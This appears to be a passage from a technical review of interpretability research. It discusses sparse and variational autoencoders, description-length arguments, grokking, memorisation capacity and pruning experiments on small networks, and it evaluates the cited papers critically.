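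The distortion in top-k comes from using the same *k* for every input. With *k* = 2, a picture of one plain red square gets as many units as a picture of a crowded street. Top-k keeps the 0.1 in (3, 0.1, 0.05), which may be noise, and drops the 4.6 in (5, 4.8, 4.6), which almost certainly isn't. Gao and colleagues describe the fixed number as probably suboptimal and would rather fix the average across inputs. A unit outside the top *k* also gets no training signal from that input, so a unit that is never in the top *k* stops learning. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the units in their autoencoders died this way. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million units, by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training dead units to reproduce what the live ones had missed.

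### What a narrow layer leaves undecided

An autoencoder can also compress without a penalty if it has few middle units. The simplest case is a linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder only multiply and add. Its solution is closely related to principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. With two middle units, the best linear autoencoder projects the data onto the plane of the first two principal components. *σ-PCA* (2023) traces this connection to work from the late 1980s.

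The axes can differ even when the plane is the same. Suppose each picture consists of three numbers: its colour *c*, its shape *s*, and a third number that hardly varies. The two middle units can hold either *c* and *s* or *c* + *s* and *s*, because the decoder can recover the colour by subtracting. Both options give identical reconstructions and therefore the same error. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) states the general rule that multiplying the encoder by any invertible matrix and the decoder by its inverse does not change the loss.

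An L2 penalty on the weights removes some of this freedom. According to *PCAE* (2026), an equal penalty on all units rules out stretching and skewing but still allows any rotation. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* proves that one can then calculate the principal components from the decoder, even though the units may not line up with them. Penalising the units by different amounts lines them up with the components in order of importance, but *PCAE* notes that this method doesn't carry over to non-linear autoencoders.

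The principal components may be no more readable than a rotated version of them. If colour and shape vary equally and are even slightly correlated, the principal components are exactly *c* + *s* and *c* − *s*. Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, so if there is room for only one unit and colour varies more than shape, the unit holds colour, even if every later decision depends on shape. A narrow bottleneck therefore determines which subspace is kept, but it does not pick out units that a person could name.

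In a non-linear autoencoder, a narrow bottleneck may not limit how much information gets through. The encoder can store two numbers in one unit by interleaving their digits, so that 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.3572, and a sufficiently flexible decoder can separate them.

### Noise as a limit on bits

The variational autoencoder closes this loophole by adding noise. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every middle unit. The unit's value is then a random draw from the bell curve with that mean and spread. Digits much finer than the spread are useless to the decoder. The loss is

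loss = reconstruction error + β Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

where the sum runs over the middle units and β is 1 in the standard version. The reconstruction error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gives to the true input. The other term measures how far each unit's bell curve is from a fixed one with mean 0 and spread 1 (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

This term is in nats, so dividing it by ln 2 gives bits. A unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input contributes 0 bits and carries no information, because its value doesn't depend on the input. If a unit has μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 for some input, it contributes about 5.5 bits for that input, and halving σ adds about one more. The average of the whole term over all inputs is an upper limit on how much information the middle layer carries about its input. In information theory, that amount of information is called the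 rate, and the reconstruction error is called the distortion. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) places variational and sparse autoencoders in this one framework.

Noise also makes some rotations of the middle units require more bits than others. Suppose changing one unit by 1 moves the reconstruction by 10, while changing the other by 1 moves it by only 1, at right angles. The first unit needs precise values, but the second can be noisy. If a 45-degree rotation mixes them, both need to be fairly precise, and reaching the same small error takes about 2.3 more bits per input. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) examines how this leads these networks to line up with principal components. If both units moved the reconstruction equally, rotating them would not change the number of bits. The preference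 therefore depends on how strongly each property affects the picture, and it takes experiments with known factors to find out whether it separates colour from shape.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder limits how many units are active instead of how many there are. For a list of activations *x*, Gao and colleagues give its usual form:

*z* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *c*) + *b*)

*x̂* = *Vz* + *c*

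loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

*E* and *V* are the encoder and decoder matrices, *b* and *c* are lists of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *z* holds the activations of the middle units, and each column of *V* is a direction in the original layer. The reconstruction *x̂* is *c* plus the directions of the active units, each multiplied by its activation. In the top-k version, the top-k rule replaces ReLU and the loss needs no L1 term.

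ReLU makes the inactive units exactly zero, which is why Rippel recommended it. However, halving every activation and doubling every direction halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, limit each direction to a length of at most 1.

Unlike the constraint of a narrow bottleneck, the L1 penalty depends on the axes. Suppose one unit stands for "red" and another for "square", and each has an activation of 1 when its property is present. A picture with only one of the properties adds 1 to the penalty, and a picture with both adds 2. If we rotate these readable units by 45 degrees and, for simplicity, allow negative activations, a picture with only one property has two activations of size 0.71, which add 1.41. A picture with both needs only one unit and also adds 1.41. If each property appears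 independently in 10% of pictures, the average penalty is 0.20 for the readable units and about 0.27 for the rotated ones. But if red and square nearly always appear together, the rotated units have the lower penalty. So the penalty favors readable units when the properties mostly appear separately, and may favor mixtures when they don't.

### Why a wider layer can be a shorter code

The L1 penalty is not a number of bits, although *Superposition as Lossy Compression* treats it as the rate. Ayonrinde and colleagues count bits directly. With *D* units and *B* bits for each value, the cost of the message described earlier has a simple upper limit:

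cost ≤ L0 × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

For the GPT-2 example, with L0 = 65, *D* = 25,000 and *B* = 7, this gives the 1,405 bits per token reported earlier, compared with 5,376 for the raw activations. The width appears only inside a logarithm, so extra units add few bits. Doubling *D* to 50,000 adds one bit for each active unit, or 65 bits in total, but the total still falls if the doubling reduces the number of active units from 65 to 62.

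The formula gives an upper limit because it includes bits for the order in which the sender lists the units, and the order doesn't matter. Sending the 65 addresses as an unordered set, which is how Fel and colleagues count them, saves about 300 bits and brings the total to about 1,100. The sender could save more by giving shorter addresses to the units that are active most often.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the sparsest possible code, which has one unit for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one unit is active at a time. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so *D* is 50,257 to the power of 128 and an address takes 1,999 bits. With 7 bits for the value, the formula gives 2,006 bits. The paper gives 13,993, which is 7 times 1,999, so they seem to have multiplied two terms that the formula adds. Their forum version has the same figure, and the preprint's record lists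 no revision since the original submission in October 2024.

On the corrected figure, the sparse autoencoder's code is still the shortest, but the one-unit code is about 1.4 times as long rather than ten times, and it is much shorter than the raw activations. These comparisons are not fair, because only the sparse autoencoder's code loses information beyond rounding. The one-unit code also needs a decoder with more entries than there are atoms in the universe, and the code length per token doesn't include the decoder.

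### The sparsest code is not always the shortest

Minimizing L0, the number of active units, leads towards a code with only one active unit per input. Gao and colleagues make the same point about reconstruction, noting that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active unit could reproduce its input perfectly and still have no structure worth studying.

A much smaller example from Ayonrinde and colleagues shows how the two measures can diverge. Suppose "red" and "square" each occur in 10% of pictures, independently, so that 1% have both. With one unit for each property, L0, the average number of active units per picture, is 0.20. Adding a third unit for "red and square", and switching the other two off whenever it is on, leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers L0 to 0.19, because pictures with both properties now activate one unit instead of two.

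A sender that reports each unit separately needs −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits on average to convey whether a unit is on, where *p* is the probability that it is on.

| Pictures with both properties | Units | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | red, square | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% (independent) | red only, square only, both | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% | red, square | 0.20 | 0.938 |
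| 8% | red only, square only, both | 0.12 | 0.685 |

When the properties are independent, the third unit makes the code sparser but longer. No code could then average fewer than 0.938 bits, because encoding independent properties together saves nothing. When 8% of pictures have both properties, the third unit brings the average code length close to the theoretical minimum of about 0.680 bits. The third unit starts to shorten the code when about 2.5% of pictures have both.

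Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Monosemanticity* that wider sparse autoencoders had finer-grained versions of the units in narrower ones, and they called this kind of division "feature splitting". Some splits are useful, such as splitting a unit for mathematical terms into units for different branches of mathematics. Others seem wasteful, such as dozens of units for the letter P in different contexts. Description length gives a criterion for which splits to accept, but L0 does not, because every split in this example lowers it.

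A less sparse code is sometimes shorter. Suppose 20% of texts mention an animal, and half of those animals are birds. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can use one unit for birds and another for all other animals, which gives an L0 of 0.20 and a code length of 0.938 bits. A hierarchical autoencoder can instead use one unit for "animal" and a second for "bird" that is encoded only when the first is on. L0 rises to 0.30 because a bird now activates two units, but the code length falls to 0.922 bits. The saving is small, but the units now match the way people classify animals. For this to work, both the encoder and the decoder need the hierarchy built in.

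### Fragments, strokes and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained sparse autoencoders with many combinations of width and number of active units, and kept those that reached the same reconstruction error on images outside the training set. They rounded the activations as coarsely as possible without noticeably increasing the error, which left about 5 bits for each non-zero value. Then they calculated how many bits each autoencoder needed per image.

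Narrow autoencoders with many active units had long codes because they had to send many values. Their units responded to small fragments that many digits share, and the densest units began to look like principal components. Very wide autoencoders with few active units also had long codes, because of the addresses needed to identify those units, and their units looked like whole digits from the training data. The autoencoder with the shortest code was between these extremes, and its units looked like pen strokes that could each appear in several different digits.

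This result illustrates the earlier table-versus-rule argument visually. A unit that stores a whole digit is close to a table entry, while a stroke is a reusable part. The result supports the idea that minimising description length produces reusable parts, whereas maximising sparsity produces memorised cases.

This is only one dataset of very simple pictures, though, and "looks like a stroke" is a judgement by eye. In one workshop version, Ayonrinde and colleagues describe the units as "qualitatively more interpretable", which seems about right. The bit counts also leave out the decoder, assuming there is enough data to make its bits per picture negligible. That is doubtful with MNIST's 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels. If the decoder's numbers also took 5 bits each, every thousand units would add about 65 bits per picture, and counting them would favour a narrower autoencoder. The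 method also requires training many autoencoders, because it chooses among finished ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest putting the bit count into the training loss instead.

### Units that make sense separately

A short code may still be impossible to interpret. GPT-2's activations depend only on the input text, so a receiver with a copy of GPT-2 can calculate them exactly from the tokens. Each new token takes at most 15.6 bits to send, about a ninetieth of what the sparse autoencoder needs. But the decoder is GPT-2 itself, so the code explains nothing about how GPT-2 works.

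Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity: the explanation of several active units together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise a person has to study combinations of units, and 25,000 units form more than 312 million pairs alone. A linear decoder meets the requirement because each unit adds its own direction to the reconstruction regardless of the others. A powerful non-linear decoder could compress further, but the effect of one unit could depend on all the rest. They accept hierarchies of units, such as animal and bird, because a person can understand each hierarchy on its own.

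The requirement applies to the sparse autoencoder's decoder, not to the network under study. That network's later layers are non-linear, so two directions that add in the reconstruction can still interact in those layers.

Even with a linear decoder, the best compression can mix concepts. Mencattini and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which every concept is either present or absent and has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. With three concepts (red, square and large) and only two units, both of which may be active at once, an autoencoder could have one unit for "square" and one for "large", but it would then miss red every time it appears. It could instead replace the "square" unit with one that always adds red and square together, which makes an error whenever only one of them is present. The mixed unit gives a lower error exactly when more than half of the squares are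 red.

This can happen even when the concepts are uncorrelated. If red and square each occur independently in 90% of pictures, most squares are red and the mixed unit does better. Mencattini and colleagues also prove, without the simplifications, that requiring purer units can never improve the best achievable combination of sparsity and error, and may make it worse. They conclude that mixed units are partly a property of the data, so a better training method alone won't remove them. The size of the effect in real networks is unknown, because nobody has a list of the true concepts to compare the units with.

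This weakens the hope, raised by the MNIST result, that the shortest description will also be the most readable. Strokes were both, but that may be only because the useful parts of handwriting occur in many different combinations.

### What each encoder assumes about the data

The encoder also imposes limits. Hindupur and colleagues examine the region of activation space where each unit is active, and work out what properties the data must have for a unit to match one concept. One encoder they study, JumpReLU, leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, which avoids L1's shrinkage.

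| Encoder | Where a unit is active | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| Top-k | Where its score is among the *k* highest | Concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |

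Suppose a layer represents small, medium and large objects at distances 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction. No flat boundary puts the medium objects alone on one side, so no ReLU or JumpReLU unit can be active for those objects only. Top-k units can't do this either. In the version that Gao and colleagues use, moving an object further from the constant *c* along the direction multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so the same units keep the highest scores.

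The number of dimensions matters because a concept may need more than one number to describe it. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), Hindupur and colleagues' summary of their own work, reports tests on artificial clusters with different numbers of dimensions. Top-k autoencoders had large errors on clusters with more dimensions than *k*. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders adapted somewhat because they can vary the number of units they use for each input, but they did badly on clusters that no flat boundary could separate.

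Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, which scores each unit by the distance between the input and a stored point, then converts the scores into activations that add up to 1, many of them exactly zero. A unit can therefore respond to a small region in the middle of the data, and the number of active units can vary. SpaDE did well on the artificial clusters, as expected since it was built to handle them, and its units were also more specific on activations from a small language model and a vision model. It has assumptions too, because it reconstructs each input as a weighted average of stored directions rather than a sum whose weights can have any total.

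*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that all the encoders in the table assume a concept is a direction. The angle of a curved line is a counterexample, because a network can represent it as a position on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), which needs two numbers. The L1 penalty on those two numbers is 1 at 0 degrees and 1.41 at 45 degrees, so it penalises some angles more than others for no good reason. The group lasso penalises the length of the pair, which is 1 at every angle.

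Fel and colleagues therefore group the units of a sparse autoencoder into blocks and limit the number of active blocks. Grouping also reduces the number of bits needed to identify the active units. By the simple formula, addressing 60 active units out of 24,000 takes about 873 bits, while addressing 20 active blocks of three units each, out of 8,000 blocks, takes about 259. On artificial data made by adding up circles, spheres and similar shapes, their block methods recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with 53% for an ordinary top-k autoencoder. The data fit the methods' assumptions exactly, so this result mainly confirms that the methods work when those assumptions hold.

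Fel and colleagues' results on real activations are stronger evidence. For DINOv3, a large vision model, they calculated a fuller description length than Ayonrinde and colleagues did, including the reconstruction error and a share of the decoder. Blocks gave a shorter code than single directions at every width and sparsity they tried, and the best size was two to four units per block. When they allowed 16 units per block, the average block still used only about three dimensions. In InceptionV1, an older image network, earlier researchers had found many neurons that each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles, and ordinary sparse autoencoders had also split the angles among many units. A single block covered all the angles. However, the individual units in a block have no meaning of their own, because the block's axes can rotate freely, as in a linear autoencoder, so Fel and colleagues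 run a principal component analysis on each block's output before interpreting it.

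## Experiments on small networks whose task has a known rule

Researchers can check whether a network has found the right rule or concepts by inventing a task whose rule they already know, training a small network on it, and examining what the network learned. The proposal to have one layer learn a reusable concept relies mainly on training on simple data first and penalising parameters. Most of these experiments test one or the other.

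### Learning a hard rule from its parts

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, used parity to build hard tasks out of easy ones. Each input has some control bits followed by some task bits. Every control bit has its own fixed group of task bits, which the network has to learn from examples. The right answer is the parity of all the task bits whose control bits are on.

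Suppose there are two control bits and four task bits. The first control bit goes with the first two task bits, and the second goes with the last two. If the task bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, the answers are:

| Control bits | Task bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The last row is a composite task, whose answer is 1 exactly when the answers to the two simple tasks differ. A network that can already do both simple tasks needs only one more step to do the composite task.

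The main experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits. Each group had four task bits, so the composite task depended on 16 bits. The networks had two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of 128 neurons each. When the training data contained the four simple tasks and the composite in equal amounts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite within two billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite, none of 40 networks learned it within two billion examples, even though they were trained on five times as many composite examples.

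This failure is hard to reconcile with the table-versus-rule argument. A network with roughly 25,000 weights can't store a table of two billion answers. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, so stating which 16 matter takes only about 49 bits. The rule was therefore by far the shortest description of the data, yet training didn't find it. Parity is hard to learn because knowing 15 of the 16 bits gives no clue about the answer, so a network that has found most of the rule does no better than one that has found none of it. When the answer depends on only four of the 64 bits, the search is much easier because there are only about 635,000 possible groups.

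Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the four simple parities and the second combines them, so the network never has to learn a 16-bit parity directly. Depth did help, since only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite, and they were much slower. But even these networks learned it faster with the simple tasks in the data than deeper ones did without them, so combining parts in a later layer can't be the whole explanation. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe a related idea from learning theory, that deep networks may be able to efficiently learn "staircase functions", whose complicated terms build on simpler ones step by step.

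The result supports the "simple data" half of the proposal, but the experiment involved no compression. Neither condition used a penalty or pruning, and the network was the same size in both. The experiment also doesn't quite test training on simple data *first*, because every batch contained both simple and composite examples from the start, although the networks did learn the simple tasks earlier. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived", and it is unclear how many real skills are this hard to learn without also learning their parts.

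### Two skills in the same neurons

Michaud and colleagues asked whether a network that learns a skill from its parts keeps those parts separate. They trained networks on six simple tasks and two composites, one made from the first three tasks and one from the last three. The two composites shared no task bits, so a network could in principle have used different neurons for each.

It usually didn't. The trained network they drew was densely connected, with no obvious structure. To look for separate skills, they switched off each neuron in turn and measured how much this changed the error on the first composite. They then removed the neurons that mattered least and trained the network for 1,000 more steps on the first composite to repair the damage. Even after they had removed as many neurons as they could without losing the first skill, some of the second skill often survived. The amount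 varied a lot with the random starting weights, and in some networks the two skills were separate enough that pruning for one removed the other.

Starting from the trained network, they next trained for another 10,000 steps on the first composite alone, with a group-lasso penalty that treated each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights as one group. The connections became visibly sparse. They could now prune more neurons without harming the first skill, and the second skill was gone at every level of pruning.

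This experiment tests the other half of the proposal, penalising parameters, and the network forgot the unwanted second skill, as hoped. But the extra training data left out that skill entirely, so part of the forgetting may have come from lack of training on it. (The brief retraining in the earlier test also left it out, but lasted a tenth as long.) More importantly, a reusable concept requires a network to retain both skills and keep them separate, which is harder than removing one, and the experiment did not test whether the penalty can do that.

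The penalty worked less well outside the parity task. Michaud and colleagues also tried to cut down Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about a billion parameters, to one that only predicts Python code. Group-lasso training made the model easier to prune, but pruning it straight away and retraining afterwards seemed more efficient. After moderate retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those scored as least important for Python, so the scores did not reveal a distinct set of "Python neurons", if the model has one.

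### Grokking and the price of a table

Grokking, first reported in 2021, is the best-known case of a network going from memorizing answers to applying a rule. A small transformer trained on some of the 12,769 sums in addition modulo 113 soon gets all the training sums right but most of the others wrong. If training continues long after that, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises to nearly 100%.

These experiments test weight decay, a form of L2 penalty, without first training the network on simple data. Varma and colleagues explain grokking by what they call efficiency. A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and the further the right answer's logit is above the others, the higher the probability the network gives that answer. Even when the network gets every training example right, larger logits still reduce the loss, so training keeps pushing the weights up while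 weight decay pushes them down. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same logits with smaller weights.

On this account, grokking requires the network to have both a circuit that memorises and one that generalises, and the generalising circuit must be more efficient but slower to learn. The network memorises first because that is quicker. As the generalising circuit develops, shifting weight to it lowers the penalty without raising the error, so the memorising circuit fades. Varma and colleagues tested this account in a simulation with two ready-made circuits whose strengths could be adjusted. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient, it never took over. When they let it learn as fast as the memorising circuit, the network generalised from the beginning.

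A network that has already learned the rule should go back to memorising if its training data shrink enough, because memorising fewer sums takes smaller weights. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums until they had learned the rule, then continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the other sums fell from perfect to nearly zero, which they call "ungrokking". The subset contained only sums that the networks had already seen, so nothing in it contradicted the rule.

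The strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on where this happened. That fits the theory, because stronger weight decay penalizes both the rule and the table more heavily. Increasing it therefore won't preserve the rule when there are too few training examples.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both. This was hard to observe. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training sums, at least six finished with clearly intermediate accuracy, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully.

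Ungrokking suggests that the layer could lose its simple rule in the last step of the proposal, when training moves on to other data. If the new data contain only a few examples of the simple task and the penalty is still on, storing those examples in a table incurs a smaller penalty than keeping the rule. Someone following the proposal would probably have to keep supplying plenty of simple examples or freeze the weights that hold the rule.

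Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete, because grokking can happen without weight decay, though it is slower and often much harder to produce. They suspect that ordinary training has a built-in preference that acts like a weak penalty, but their experiments don't identify it.

### When the table no longer fits

A more direct way to apply pressure is to give a network more data than it can store. This requires knowing its capacity, which *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured with random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits and no pattern to learn. A model must therefore have memorised anything it could predict about a training sequence.

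As the researchers added sequences, the number of bits stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters could therefore store about 5,100 of these sequences. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits were not used to store the sequences.

Morris and colleagues then switched to real text, which does contain general patterns. To separate learning these patterns from memorisation, they counted as memorised only the information about the training texts that a stronger reference model, trained on much more text, didn't also have. Memorisation rose with the size of the dataset until the model reached its capacity, and then fell. Predictions on new text got worse as the dataset approached that capacity and improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. Models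 trained on the largest datasets could still complete some of their training texts word for word, but they completed texts they had never seen almost exactly as often, so those completions came from general knowledge of the language.

They call the change "grokking", but it happens between models trained on datasets of different sizes, whereas the late switch on modular addition happens during a single training run.

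Morris and colleagues offer as "one theory" that a model whose capacity is full has to share information between examples, which forces it to generalise. Their experiment does not prove this, because a larger dataset also contains more evidence about the general patterns, and that could explain the generalisation instead.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, provide some evidence against the simple version of the theory. They trained small transformers of different sizes on the same modular division data. (Dividing *a* by *b* modulo a prime means finding the number that gives *a* when multiplied by *b*.) With the prime 113 and half of the questions used for training, there are 6,328 answers to learn, or about 43,300 bits. Their transformers could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so a network should need about 55,000 parameters to store the answers as a table.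 This is far less storage per parameter than Morris and colleagues found, so neither figure should be assumed to apply to all networks.

Networks with somewhat more than 55,000 parameters had room for the table but still learned the rule without delay. Only considerably larger networks memorised first and generalised later. Lack of room for the table therefore doesn't fully explain why networks generalised.

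Song and Ye explain this by speed. They timed how long networks of each size took to memorise the same number of random answers, and the time depended mainly on how full the network would be:

epochs to memorise ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1*f*)

The ratio *f* is the size of the table divided by the network's capacity. Memorising the table takes about 37 epochs (passes through the training data) when *f* is 0.1, and about 3,100 when *f* is 0.5. A table that only just fits is therefore very slow to memorise, and the network learns the rule first.

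Across ten primes, the network size at which memorising became faster than generalising correlated closely with the size at which consistent grokking began (rank correlation 0.988), but was typically about 48% higher. The fitted formulas also predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Song and Ye found five exceptions between 173 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

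These results give small networks an advantage, but a narrower one than the proposal needs. Making the network smaller removed the memorising phase but did not make the rule any quicker to find. The larger networks that grokked also learned the rule, and in fewer epochs, with each doubling of the parameters cutting the number by slightly more than half. They showed a delay between memorising and learning the rule because they memorised even sooner. Each epoch takes more computation in a larger network, so the saving in total computation was small.

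### Networks that learn the rule but don't compress

Greenspan and colleagues mention that networks that have grokked are not always especially easy to compress, citing an experiment in *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025). One might expect them to be, because grokking looks like compression, with a compact rule replacing a bulky table. The experiment's result holds under quite narrow conditions.

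Manning-Coe and colleagues compared networks that grokked with networks that learned the same task steadily, whereas most studies of grokking compare a network before and after it starts to generalise. They produced both kinds by changing the scale of the starting weights, because large starting weights encourage memorising. On addition modulo 113, both kinds learned the same trigonometric features, and each neuron mostly handled one frequency.

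They measured compressibility by removing increasing fractions of the smallest weights in each layer and recording the accuracy at each fraction. Compressibility is 1/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the average accuracy over all fractions from 0% to 100%. A network with perfect accuracy until 80% of its weights were removed, and zero accuracy after that, would score 5.

The networks that had grokked were all about equally compressible. Among those that learned steadily, networks with smaller starting weights were more compressible, well above the level of the grokked networks, but had somewhat higher error on the training data. When the researchers also increased weight decay tenfold, they could delete 95% of the weights with a 5% drop in accuracy.

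However, this advantage disappeared when each training step used 200 examples instead of 64. It also didn't appear in a second task, where networks classified grids of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, as ordered or not. These results indicate that grokking doesn't guarantee a more compressible network, but they don't establish that steady training generally produces one.

Features were less interpretable in the most heavily compressed networks, where the measure of how cleanly each neuron handled a single frequency fell by nearly a factor of ten. These networks were close to failing altogether, and ones with 30% more weight decay did not learn. Compressibility and interpretability also conflicted during normal training, though less severely. Compressibility peaked shortly after a network generalised, then declined while its neurons were still becoming cleaner.

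Manning-Coe and colleagues also found no relationship between compressibility and the learning coefficient, the measure of complexity from singular learning theory. Urdshals and colleagues had found a close relationship, but they compressed language models by rounding the weights, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. They show that a network's compressibility can depend on the method of compression.

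*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) compares a memorising network with a grokked one on a task that requires tracking how many nested brackets are open. Linear probes recovered 99% of the variation in which bracket was present from the memorising network, but only 30% from the grokked one. For nesting depth, the figures were 95% and 71%. A small non-linear network could read the depth from the grokked network almost perfectly, so the grokked network still encoded depth, but in a form that linear probes could only partly recover.

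The paper calls the grokked network's code "compressed" and "abstract", and it is abstract in the sense that it drops detail the task doesn't need. But a clean direction for each concept would have been easier to find in the network that memorised. The result comes from only one task, and the probes don't test whether the directions stay the same across contexts, as the abstraction score would.

### Pruning a network that draws a skull

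In the parity and addition tasks, researchers know the rule but have to work out what a good internal solution looks like. For a few pictures made with Picbreeder, they already have one. Picbreeder users "bred" images by choosing their favourites, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the small networks that drew them. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. The networks that produced a skull, a butterfly and an apple are neatly organised into parts that make sense separately. Ordinary training can produce networks that copy the same pictures closely, but it tends to spread each part over many neurons.

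In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked whether pruning could recover the tidy version. This tests removing parameters without training on simple data first. To find redundant neurons, their method compares the patterns that neurons in the same layer produce over the whole picture. It then deletes one neuron at random from each nearly identical pair. The network trains a little more, and the process repeats.

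For the skull, this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, a cut of about 94%. The remaining neurons had clearer patterns, many of them symmetrical like the skull. Do and colleagues report that three standard pruning methods produced nothing comparable when they reduced the network to the same number of weights.

They also scored the networks automatically by changing each remaining weight slightly, one at a time, redrawing the picture, and asking a vision-language model (an AI system that answers questions about images) whether the picture still showed a skull. The score is the fraction of weights for which the model answered yes. All three standard methods scored 0 on all three pictures. Similarity-based pruning scored above 0 on every picture, and scored higher with training algorithms that reached a lower error, but its lowest scores were only 0.05 to 0.07.

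This score is a rather indirect measure of reusable parts. A weight passes if changing it leaves a recognisable skull, but that weight might control something sensible, such as the width of the jaw, or it might hardly do anything. A pruned network that no longer drew a skull even before its weights were changed would score zero, whatever its parts were like. The final judgement also comes from another neural network. Do and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect, and rely on its agreement with what they could see in the neurons' patterns.

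In tests that added or removed up to three layers, the score peaked at one depth and fell quickly on either side. The best depth differed between pictures, and those whose image files compressed less well tended to need deeper networks, though with a lot of scatter. So either adding or removing layers can destroy reusable parts.

Do and colleagues try to explain this by counting solutions. As a network gets wider or deeper than it needs to be, the number of untidy solutions grows much faster than the number of tidy ones, so training is less likely to land on a tidy one. The idea is plausible, but the mathematics is inconsistent. They say the fraction of solutions that are tidy approaches 1 at the ideal size, but for a picture with three parts, their formula gives at most 0.56 at that size and their table of predictions gives 0.0026. The table appears to use a different power of the width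 from the formula.

A small simulation by Do and colleagues gives better evidence than the proof. They trained networks to add up three striped patterns. Neurons most often specialised in a single pattern when each layer had six neurons, and they became less specialised as the layers got wider. However, each pattern had its own on-off switch in the input, so the network received the parts already separated and only had to avoid mixing them, which is easier than separating colour from shape in a picture.

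When a single network had to draw all three Picbreeder images, the same pruning method no longer produced readable parts. Do and colleagues suggest that the images require different depths, so the network rebuilds similar parts in several layers. This result bears most directly on reuse, because the proposal depends on parts that survive when the network has other things to learn. A part that helps to draw one skull is reusable only in a weak sense.

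### Putting the steps together

Alternating between compression and ordinary training might let a network do both. Wang (2026), in *Joint Training Across Multiple Activation Sparsity Regimes*, tried this with active units rather than weights. An image classifier started with all units available, and a top-k rule limited how many could be active, allowing slightly fewer after each pass through the data. When accuracy on the training images dropped too far, the limit returned to its starting value and the cycle repeated. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the best accuracy on test images rose from 86.9% to about 88.0%.

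Each version was run only once, so the difference could be partly luck. The best results also came after the limit had been relaxed, not while the network was at its sparsest. Wang suggests that the alternation may matter more than the sparsity. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the network's concepts became more abstract or easier to interpret.

Training on easy examples first is an older idea than these experiments, and so is pruning after each task to free weights for the next. But none of these experiments tests the full procedure, in which a layer learns a simple part of the data under a penalty and the network then learns the rest. Michaud and colleagues come closest because they used both simple tasks and a penalty, but they applied the penalty to a composite task, and only after the network had learned everything.

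The parity task would suit a proper test of whether the penalty helps or hinders learning the composite task. One group of networks could learn the four simple tasks under the penalty before training on the composite, a second could do the same without the penalty, and a third could train under the penalty on all the data from the start. The test would compare how many networks in each group learn the composite. To measure abstraction, one could check whether the direction that separates the two answers to the first simple task stays the same when the answers to the other three change.

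## Experiments on image autoencoders with known factors

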